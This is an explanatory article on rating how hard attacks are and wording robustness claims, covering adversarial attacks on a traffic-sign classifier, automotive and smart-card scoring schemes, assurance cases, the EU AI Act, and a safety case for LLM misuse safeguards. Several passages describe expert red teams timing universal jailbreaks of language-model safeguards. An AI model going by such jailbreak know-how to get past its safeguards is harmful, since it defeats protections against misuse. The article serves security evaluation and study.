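Suppose half of all attempts succeed and each success does €1 million of harm. The expected harm is €500,000 a year if there is one attempt a year, but €5,000 a year if there is one attempt a century. The right amount to spend on a defence differs a hundredfold between the two cases, although the classifier is the same. Robust accuracy and attack success rates help estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds.

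Records of past use supply the first factor for accidents, but they are a poor guide to attacks because attackers can start or stop for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook of an international scheme for testing the security of IT products, considers estimating the number of attempts from attackers' motivation and finds that this works only at the extremes. A highly motivated attacker will probably attack soon and an unmotivated one will not, but it is hard to derive a probability for cases in between. The value of the target does not provide one either, since it depends largely on who is judging it.

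### Five factors and one total

The handbook, which ISO publishes as ISO/IEC 18045, instead scores the effort that an attack requires. It calls this the attack potential, and adds it up from five factors. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, includes a version of the method as one of three examples that manufacturers may use. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the standard's example values:

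| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Specialist expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the product | public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
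| Equipment | standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the techniques for devising new attacks. Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. The window of opportunity reflects how much access to the product the attacker needs, and how many copies.

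The total determines the rating. EVITA, a European research project on vehicle security that began in 2008, had already converted the total into a number it called the attack probability. *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, by Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, sets out that conversion, which is shown here beside the other two scales.

| Total points | Attack potential needed (Common Criteria) | Attack probability (EVITA) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
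|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 5 | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 4 | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | 2 | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 | Very low |

The labels run in opposite directions. An attack that needs high attack potential is difficult, while an attack with high feasibility is easy.

EVITA's scores are ranks. An attack scored 5 is easier than one scored 4, but neither score corresponds to a number of attacks per year. Converting the scores to frequencies would require records of how often people attacked systems with each score. Unger and colleagues call such a quantity "attack feasibility" because they argue that "probability" is misleading when nobody has calculated a statistical probability.

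Attack difficulty and probability still get mixed up. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) bases a feasibility rating on two entries in a public catalogue of attacks, the skill required and the "likelihood of attack occurrence", and describes the result as an estimate of effort. But an attack can be difficult and common, or easy and rare, so a reader cannot tell whether the combined rating reflects difficulty or likelihood.

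### One attack on a sign classifier, scored twice

Suppose a researcher invents a way to make a traffic-sign classifier misread altered images, and later publishes the code. The levels below are illustrative.

| Factor | First inventor | Someone with the published code |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 6 months, 17 | up to 1 week, 1 |
| Expertise | expert, 6 | proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge | restricted, 3 | public, 0 |
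| Window of opportunity | easy, 1 | easy, 1 |
| Equipment | standard, 0 | standard, 0 |
| Total | 27 | 5 |
| Feasibility | very low | high |

The attack's rating moves from one end of the scale to the other, and elapsed time accounts for 16 of the 22 points. If a successful attack would have a severe impact, the risk value in the standard's example matrix rises from 2 to the maximum of 5. The classifier has not changed, so its minimum distortion, probabilistic robustness and true robust accuracy are the same as before.

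The inventor's score may also be too high. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so the inventor might have developed the attack on a public model without any restricted information. That would lower the total to 24 and raise the feasibility rating from very low to low.

Cars stay on the road for well over a decade, so for most of that time the second score is the safer one for the manufacturer to use. Breier and Hou recommend it for hardware attacks, rating each hardware step for a follower who reproduces a known attack unless there is evidence that the attacker must repeat the difficult part on every unit.

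### Four ratings for one hardware step

Breier and Hou scored four kinds of attack on the electronics in vehicles. Three of them changed rating with the assumptions about the attacker. One, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its software, took all four ratings:

| Assumed attacker | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First to attack this kind of chip, unlimited access | 27 | very low |
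| Follower who must remove and replace the part unnoticed | 21 | low |
| Follower in a workshop | 15 | medium |
| Follower who owns the car or a spare part | 11 | high |

The chip is the same in every row and has no special protection, yet its risk value for an impact one step below severe ranges from 1 to 4. Breier and Hou conclude that the result depends mainly on how much attackers already know and who they are, two inputs unrelated to the chip.

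The standard's other two example methods avoid this instability only by ignoring most of the differences. One looks solely at whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby, locally or by physical contact, and always rates physical attacks very low. The other multiplies four numbers from a common scale for software vulnerabilities:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where V stands for the attack vector, C for complexity, P for the privileges needed and U for whether a user has to take part. With physical access, E cannot exceed 0.91, and the method rates everything up to 1.05 very low. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on vehicle components, all of them successful, and both methods would have rated all ten very low. The ten are a deliberate selection of successes, so they cannot show how often a very low rating is right.

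*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two attacks on a vehicle's internal network. The first required confidential design data and scored 21 points, which is rated as low feasibility. The second had practically the same effect without that data and scored 8, which is rated as high feasibility. For a severe impact, this change raised the risk value from 3 to 5.

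The whole 13-point drop is attributed to removing the knowledge requirement, but the knowledge factor accounts for only seven points. Elapsed time and expertise account for three each. Lowering the knowledge factor alone would have given 14 points and a medium rating. It may be reasonable to say that an attacker who needs no design data also needs less time and skill, but that is a separate judgement, and it changes the rating from medium to high.

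The example also shows that a difficulty rating, like a reported robust accuracy, describes only the best attack that anyone has found so far.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Evaluators of smart cards account for the publication of attacks by scoring each attack in two phases. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft that the European Commission had not adopted when ENISA published it, calls these phases identification and exploitation. Identification covers creating the attack and demonstrating that it works, and it produces a step-by-step script. Exploitation covers repeating the attack on another card, which evaluators assume a different attacker does using the script.

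Each phase has its own point scale. Work that takes between a week and a month scores 3 in identification and 6 in exploitation, so a slow attack gets a higher rating if the slow part must be repeated for every card. If identification reveals a secret key that all cards share, exploitation normally adds no points, because the script already contains the key.

We can apply these tables to the sign classifier, although ENISA did not design them for it:

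| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | more than a month, 5 | less than a week, 4 |
| Expertise | expert, 5 | proficient, 2 |
| Knowledge | restricted, 2 | public, 0 |
| Samples of the product | fewer than 10, 0 | fewer than 10, 0 |
| Equipment | standard, 1 | standard, 2 |
| Total | 13 | 8 |

The two columns separate what the single score combined. Anyone deciding how to respond to a published attack can look at the 8 and ignore the 13.

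But the method then adds the columns, which gives 21 and a rating of Enhanced-Basic. An attack with 8 points for identification and 13 for exploitation would have the same total, though it would be easy to discover and hard to repeat. Publication also eventually lowers the total, because evaluators stop awarding points for the time and expertise that went into inventing a technique once it has been around for long enough. If they removed all ten of those points here, the total would fall to 11, which is too low for any rating.

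ENISA acknowledges that full sharing between attackers is a worst-case assumption, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. The assumption seems realistic for attacks on classifiers, because researchers routinely publish code.

O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists the difficulties an industry body has had in applying the smart-card method to connected devices. The method concentrates on physical attacks, but remote attacks matter more for a device that is always online. It also counts samples, which makes sense if an attack destroys cards but has little relevance to a remote attack. It hardly considers attacks that combine several weaknesses. For many connected devices, breaking one unit does limited damage, and the serious danger is an attack that then spreads easily to the rest. A classifier has the same problem,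 because every car in a fleet may run the same network.

O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic for rating how long a software attack takes. The effect could be large. If an agent let a layman do in a day what had taken an expert a month, the automotive score would fall by ten points without anyone publishing anything about the product.

### What a rating does well

The main advantage of a difficulty rating is that nobody has to forecast attackers' intent. Whether an attack takes an expert a week depends on the attack and the product, and evaluators can investigate it by trying the attack. Under Common Criteria, evaluators perform penetration tests where the theoretical analysis needs confirmation. People who dispute a rating can therefore argue from evidence, but they have little to test if they disagree about how many criminals will take an interest in stop signs next year.

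A rating also supports a conditional claim, such as "the evaluators found no successful attack that requires less than High attack potential." Users can then judge whether attackers with High attack potential are likely to be interested in the product. Under Common Criteria, one successful attack below the required level is enough to fail the product, however many others it resists.

Ratings help most when they compare ways of doing the same damage. Breier and Hou propose a way to compare attacks without points, in which one attack dominates another if it is no harder on any of the five factors and can cause at least as much damage. If missing a stop sign is as dangerous as misreading it, knocking the sign over dominates altering the image, so the manufacturer should deal with knocked-over signs first.

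This comparison also confirms part of the double scoring above. Someone with the published code needs no more than the inventor on any factor and less on three, so the attack has become easier under any sensible choice of points. Only the size of the change, from very low to high, depends on the values in the table.

### The trouble with adding points

The levels within each factor have a clear order, but the distances between them are conventional. Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Adding the values assumes that a point for time equals a point for expertise or secrecy.

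Under the automotive values, if access is unlimited and the equipment is standard, an attack that takes a layman more than six months with public information scores 19. An attack that takes a team of experts in several fields one day but requires strictly confidential documents also scores 19. Both are therefore rated as medium feasibility. Any patient hobbyist could carry out the first, but the second probably requires an insider, so a manufacturer would defend against them quite differently.

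Small differences in the scoring table or the attack time can also change a rating a lot. Suppose an attack takes an expert six weeks, with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. The Common Criteria table has a level for up to two months, worth 7 points, which brings the total to 13. The automotive table has no level between one month and six months, so the time scores 17 and the total is 23. On the automotive thresholds, 13 means high feasibility and 23 means low. If the attack took four weeks, both tables would give 10.

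A large increase in the effort an attack takes can leave its rating in the same band. Common Criteria gives the example of guessing a numeric code at a terminal that allows 60 guesses an hour. A four-digit code without repeated digits or simple sequences has 5,026 possible values, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average, which the example scores as 1 point. By the same rules, a six-digit code has 151,190 possible values and takes about 52 days of continuous guessing, which scores 7. The second attack takes 30 times the effort, yet both scores fall in the lowest band, Basic.

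Common Criteria recognises several other limits. The factors are not independent, because an attacker can often save time by using better equipment or more expertise. The score leaves out attacks that rely on an unlikely chance event, although evaluators may use that reliance on chance to justify a different rating. Several weaknesses that are each hard to exploit may also be easier to exploit together.

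Analysts also apply the scales differently. Breier and Hou cite critics in the car industry who say that the method produces inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality, and that people interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. Breier and Hou hope their more explicit rules will improve agreement, but they have not yet tested this with independent teams.

The automotive score has no factor for whether the defender would notice the attack. In ud din and Ahmed's assessment, four attacks that at least one monitor caught most of the time received the same maximum risk value as one that the monitors almost always missed. They propose

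risk = 1 + impact × feasibility × share of the attack that the best monitor misses.

This lowers the scores of the four detectable attacks to between 1.0 and 2.4 and leaves the other at 4.9. The order is sensible, but the formula multiplies a measured share by two ranks, so the scores are not precise to one decimal place.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure effort directly instead of assigning points. They tested a network that recognises German street signs, and studied poisoning, in which the attacker alters training data, rather than the evasion attacks discussed so far. The attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 6%. It took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds of computing, and used 9% of the processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. Schröder and Breier found no common unit for these quantities and concluded that readers must interpret them individually.

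Their measure of damage was easier to combine, but the published total of 4.62 cannot be right. It is the sum of the losses on four accuracy scores that each run from 0 to 1, so the maximum is 4. Their own results add up to 3.89.

The attack-potential method combines similar factors into a single number only because a committee set their relative weights in advance. These weights are convenient for ranking attacks, but they don't establish how many seconds of computing are equivalent to one step of planning.

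### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers measure a system's reliability by the probability that it runs for a given time without failing. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed similar measures for security, such as the rate of breaches or the probability of completing a mission without a breach. They objected that existing security levels reflected how many safeguards a developer had built in rather than how well the system resisted attack.

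Time is a poor scale for this, because a weak system can go for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. The natural replacement is the effort that attackers spend. If E is the effort at which an attacker first succeeds, the security counterpart of reliability is

R(e) = Pr[ E > e ],

the probability that the system withstands an effort of e.

In the code-guessing example we know this function exactly. Each guess has the same chance of being right, so after e hours

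R(e) = 1 − 60e/5,026,

until the attacker runs out of codes at about 84 hours. An attacker who has one hour succeeds 1.2% of the time, and one who has eight hours succeeds 9.6% of the time. The score of 1 point discards this information. With the function, the owner of the system could work out what a shorter lockout or a longer code would achieve.

For most systems, the function is much harder to obtain. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* predicts that effort will be a "rather complex" variable that includes the attacker's education, skill and experience. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) ran two experiments to investigate the problems of measuring effort and the reward attackers get from a breach. An hour of an expert's work is not equivalent to an hour of a beginner's, and a hundred people who each try for an hour may achieve less than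 one person who works for a hundred hours and learns along the way.

Publishing an attack also affects this measure, because a classifier that took months to breach the first time may then take minutes to breach again. R(e) therefore describes the system only for attackers with a stated amount of prior knowledge.

An effort curve, R(e), gives the chance of a breach if attackers spend a certain effort. Even a perfect curve does not give a probability of attack, because someone still has to estimate how much effort attackers will spend. Unlike a rating, the curve can be combined with that estimate in an ordinary calculation. If half of attackers gave up on the four-digit code after an hour and the other half after eight hours, 5.4% of them would succeed.

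### Hours of expert work on AI safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a measure of this kind for the safeguards that stop language models from helping with dangerous requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests. They needed about ten minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second.

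Hours have a natural zero and a constant unit, so we can say that the second model took about 40 times as long. A feasibility rating does not support this comparison. The automotive table would score both efforts 0 for elapsed time because each took no more than one day. Time in hours is also useful alongside an attack success rate, which depends heavily on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

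A rating of attack difficulty can be very imprecise if it is based on one team's result. Suppose a single team succeeds after seven hours, and the chance of success in each hour is constant. The 95% confidence interval for the average effort then runs from about two hours to 277. On the same assumptions, the times measured for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. Several independent teams would give a much better estimate.

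An estimate of the expert effort needed to jailbreak a model depends on who the experts are, what tools they have, and what they know about earlier jailbreaks. A team that has just broken one model may be faster on the next. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy it, until the developer blocks it. Developers can update a hosted model quickly, so a published jailbreak is less serious than a flaw in a chip that stays in a car for 15 years.

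Seven hours is little work for a determined group. The measure is more informative about casual misuse, because many people will give up long before then.

### Calculating whether an attacker will try

Adversarial risk analysis, which statisticians developed in the late 2000s, attempts to calculate the missing probability. It treats the attacker as someone who makes decisions, and the defender as someone who is unsure about the attacker's aims. In outline, the defender:

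1. lists the attacks that are available, including the option of doing nothing;
2. writes down what each would cost the attacker, how likely it is to succeed and what the attacker would gain;
3. replaces each unknown value with a probability distribution;
4. draws values from these distributions many times and records which option the attacker would choose;
5. uses the share of draws in which the attacker chooses an attack as its probability.

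This extends Dalvi and colleagues' cost-and-gain rule for spammers to a defender who does not know the attacker's costs and gains.

Suppose an attack on the sign classifier succeeds half the time. The attacker will try it if half the gain is more than the cost. The defender can only say that the gain is between zero and a maximum, with all values equally likely.

| Cost to the attacker | Chance of an attack if the gain is at most €10,000 | If it is at most €5,000 |
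|---|---|---|
| €2,000, for the inventor | 60% | 20% |
| €100, with published code | 98% | 96% |

A feasibility rating could inform the first column, because it reflects what the attack costs. The table shows that this cost is nearly enough to estimate the probability of attack when the attack is very cheap, because almost any gain justifies it and the assumed maximum gain hardly matters. If the attack is expensive, halving the maximum gain cuts the probability to a third, and no test of the classifier can show which maximum is right.

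The method makes the defender's assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them one at a time. It also assumes that attackers calculate as the model does, which may not be true of vandals or people who attack systems for fun. The result depends on the list in the first step. If the attacker can knock the sign over for almost nothing and gains just as much from that, the calculated probability of an attack on the classifier falls to zero in both rows, even though the version with published code still has a high feasibility rating.

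## How should a robustness claim be worded?

Nobody can check the claim "the sign classifier is robust" without knowing which version of the classifier, which changes and which attacker it refers to. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, has a separate element called context for the scope and assumptions that limit a claim. For robustness, a complete claim states six things:

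- The quantity, such as a failure rate or a certified radius, and what counts as a failure. Dong and colleagues distinguish reliability claims, which concern failures in general, from safety claims, which concern only failures that matter for safety.
- The inputs covered, which may be a fixed list of photographs or everything a system meets under a stated operational profile.
- The perturbation set or the attacker's abilities, including what the attacker knows about the network.
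- The attacker's budget in queries, attempts, hours or money. A proof allows an unlimited budget, and a claim about accidents assumes no attacker at all.
- The confidence level.
- The conditions under which the claim lapses, such as a new camera, a retrained network or a set date.

People easily confuse the confidence level with a probability inside the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the confidence level to a weather forecaster's track record, which is separate from the forecast. If a classifier makes no errors in 100,000 independent trials, its failure rate is below 1 in 21,000 at 99% confidence, below 1 in 33,000 at 95%, and below 1 in 144,000 at 50%. A developer who leaves out the confidence level can quote the lowest of these rates without disclosing that it holds at only 50% confidence.

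Statistical confidence also accounts only for sampling error. The claim may still be false because the usage log was unrepresentative or the tested software was not the installed version. Barrett and colleagues examined a small argument with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, they would be only about 70% confident in the conclusion.

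### Four claims for one classifier

A defeater is a reason an assurance case could fail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating defeaters explicitly, because they show where a system needs further protection. The four claims below concern version 3.2 of a stop-sign classifier in a fleet of cars. The classifier and all the figures are invented.

The first claim is about failures under natural noise:

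> Over the next six months, version 3.2 will mislabel fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the stop signs this fleet passes, when nobody is trying to fool it (95% confidence). The claim lapses if the camera changes or if more than 1% of photographs have low sun behind the sign.

To support the claim, testers check 10,000 randomly chosen signs from the fleet's log, using one photograph of each, and find four errors. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.00092. A fifth error would have raised the bound to 0.00105, which is too high for the claim.

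This claim would fail if the operational profile shifted or if the log left out some of the fleet's roads. Dong and colleagues suggest continuing to estimate the key quantities during operation, which could reveal such a shift. Readers often mistake a claim like this for the stronger claim that only 1 in 1,000 attempts to fool the classifier would succeed, for which the log provides no evidence.

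The second claim gives a certified radius:

> Version 3.2 correctly labels all 620 photographs on list A, even if an attacker changes any or all of the pixel values by up to 0.005 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds whatever the attacker knows and however long they search. The claim no longer applies if anyone changes the network or the software that prepares its input.

The evidence is a proof for each photograph, produced by a sound verifier that accounts for rounding and for any processing before the network. This claim needs no statistical confidence level, but a claim based on randomised smoothing would need one that covers all 620 certificates together.

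A single altered photograph within the radius that gets the wrong label disproves the claim. People read it as the stronger claim that the radius applies to every photograph. If the 620 came from a random sample of 1,000, the manufacturer could also claim with 95% confidence that at least 59% of similar photographs have no adversarial example within 0.005, though a driver couldn't know from this whether the next sign is one of them.

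The third claim reports robust accuracy under named attacks:

> Of 1,000 randomly chosen test photographs, version 3.2 labelled 470 correctly under every attack in AutoAttack and under PGD with ten restarts of 100 steps. The attacker knew the whole network and could change each pixel value by at most 0.03. True robust accuracy on such photographs is therefore at most 50% (95% confidence).

The evidence is the altered images and the attack settings, reported in enough detail for others to repeat the test. A mistake in the evaluation could undermine the claim, for example if some altered images exceeded the limit of 0.03. A stronger attack would only lower the figure of 470, so "at most 50%" would still be true.

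Readers usually take such a figure to mean that at least 47% of photographs withstand every change of up to 0.03, but a stronger attack could disprove that.

The fourth claim concerns resistance up to a stated attack potential:

> By 1 December 2026, evaluators had spent 60 working days looking for attacks that make version 3.2, as installed in the car, misread an uncovered and undamaged stop sign. They had found none that scored below 14 points on the Common Criteria scale. The claim lapses after a year, or when someone publishes a new attack on this network or camera.

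Here the points combine the attacker's abilities and budget. The evidence consists of penetration tests and a list of possible attacks with their scores. There is no statistical confidence level, so a reader has to judge how skilled and thorough the evaluators were.

The fourth claim covers the installed system. The third shows that anyone who controls the pixel values can easily fool the network itself, so the fourth depends on how well the car protects its camera. If attackers could easily reach the camera's output, an attack with published code might score as little as 5 points, as in the earlier example. One successful attack below 14 points defeats the claim, even if it is an old attack that has become easier.

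People may mistake the fourth claim for a statement that attacks are unlikely. The claim also excludes covering the sign, the simple attack that Bloomfield and colleagues mention. *Safety case template for frontier AI* lists out-of-scope claims to show how a partial argument fits into a full one, and a case for the car would similarly have to show where it deals with covered signs.

### One argument with two branches

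Bloomfield and colleagues write that systems "are not safe if they are not secure". They recommend building security into the safety case from the start, and point to PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles. One of their standard argument steps, decomposition, divides a claim into parts that need different evidence.

Suppose the main claim is that misread stop signs will not make the fleet more dangerous than human drivers. The argument then divides as follows:

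- Accidents: the classifier mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000 signs in ordinary use, and the car's map catches enough of these errors.
- Attacks: evaluators found no attack below 14 points, and the manufacturer can respond to a more difficult one before it spreads through the fleet. The certificates and the AutoAttack results belong here as supporting evidence.
- Side claim: the two branches cover every cause of a misread sign, and an attacker cannot disable the protection against accidents. If the car relies on its map to catch errors, this includes showing that the attacker cannot also alter the map.

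A single figure for total risk is the average of the accident rate, 0.001, and the failure rate for photographs under attack, 53%, weighted by the share of signs that someone attacks, as in Goodfellow's formula for choosing between models. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.00053, which cannot be the total risk because it is lower than the accident rate alone.

With these two rates, the total is 0.0010 if nobody attacks, 0.0015 if someone attacks one sign in 1,000, and 0.0063 if someone attacks one in 100. Neither branch includes the share of signs attacked. An analyst can estimate it, but that estimate is another claim, with its own evidence and defeaters. The 53% also applies only to an attacker who controls the pixel values.

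Keeping the branches separate also makes the case easier to update. A new attack may invalidate the security claims without changing the accident rate, and a snowy winter may change only the accident rate.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law similarly separates errors and faults from attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the AI Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate.

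*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) connects paragraph 4 with non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. On that reading, the first of the four claims is evidence for paragraph 4 and the other three are evidence for paragraph 5. The paper also notes that only paragraph 4 includes the words "as possible". Taken literally, paragraph 5 is therefore stricter, although it also says that technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and risks.

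Nolte and colleagues criticise the division as artificial. For example, a photograph of a sticker on a stop sign is the same whether a child put it there for fun or an attacker chose its position to fool the network. The division is still useful for choosing evidence. A manufacturer can count how often children put stickers on signs, but that count is not enough evidence about an attacker, who will look for one that fools the network.

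Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for either kind of resilience, and it does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

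Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the stop-sign classifier.

The 2026 regulation left the wording of Article 15 unchanged, but it lets a system satisfy the article's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This route does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a manufacturer that uses it still needs evidence about errors and faults.

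Providers also lack official guidance on what evidence is enough. Systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, and it concerned quality management.

### The wording of a published safety case

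Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. Its safeguards include training the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters and account bans. The main claim is that, with these safeguards, the assistant does not pose a risk above a threshold T, measured as expected harm. Most of the six parts appear elsewhere in the case:

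| Part | How the case states it |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Expected harm, for example deaths per year |
| Inputs | Requests for help with one pathway to harm |
| Attacker | A novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 |
| Budget | More than two weeks per attempt, with a distribution for how long novices will continue |
| Confidence | No figure; experts judge whether the estimates are conservative |
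| Lapse | The developer removes safeguards or stops following its policies for responding to new risks |

The limit to novices is a claim that needs evidence. The case depends on the claim that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along this one pathway. If the assistant also substantially helped a skilled group, the argument would fail even if the safeguards performed exactly as tested.

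A paid red team tests the safeguards by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and makes two a day, so the work takes 30 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and some novices will give up before then. The developer then multiplies the average chance of success by the attempts per year and the harm per success, as in the earlier formula for expected harm.

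The red team's results affect only the chance that an attempt succeeds. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, so this case includes an attack rate, which the stop-sign tests could not supply. Clymer and colleagues assume that this rate is fixed, even in their simulation of what happens after someone releases a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. But an easier attack may attract more people, and twice as many attempts would double the calculated risk without changing the red team's results.

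The main claim is also worded in two ways that are not equivalent, that the assistant "does not pose risk" above T and that it "does not increase risks" above T. Suppose T is 10 expected deaths a year and the assistant raises the risk from 8 to 11. The total is above T, but the increase is only 3. The model calculates the increase, so T should be a limit on added risk. However, the printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success rate for an assistant without safeguards. This is apparently a misprint, because the calculated increase could then never be above zero, however weak the safeguards were.

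The deadline for fixing problems varies too. In the summary, the developer has one month after finding that risk is rising towards the threshold, while in the full case it has one month after finding that risk is above the threshold. The second deadline alone would allow the main claim to be false for weeks, but another part of the case closes this gap by requiring the risk forecast for the next month to stay below the threshold. In one simulation with example values, risk took three months to cross the threshold after all the safeguards failed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days.

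They describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A main claim that included its limits might read: "As long as the developer maintains its safeguards and follows its response policies, this assistant adds at most T to the expected yearly harm from novices with less than $30,000 who pursue this pathway, provided they make no more than the assumed number of attempts." This claim would still need a confidence level.
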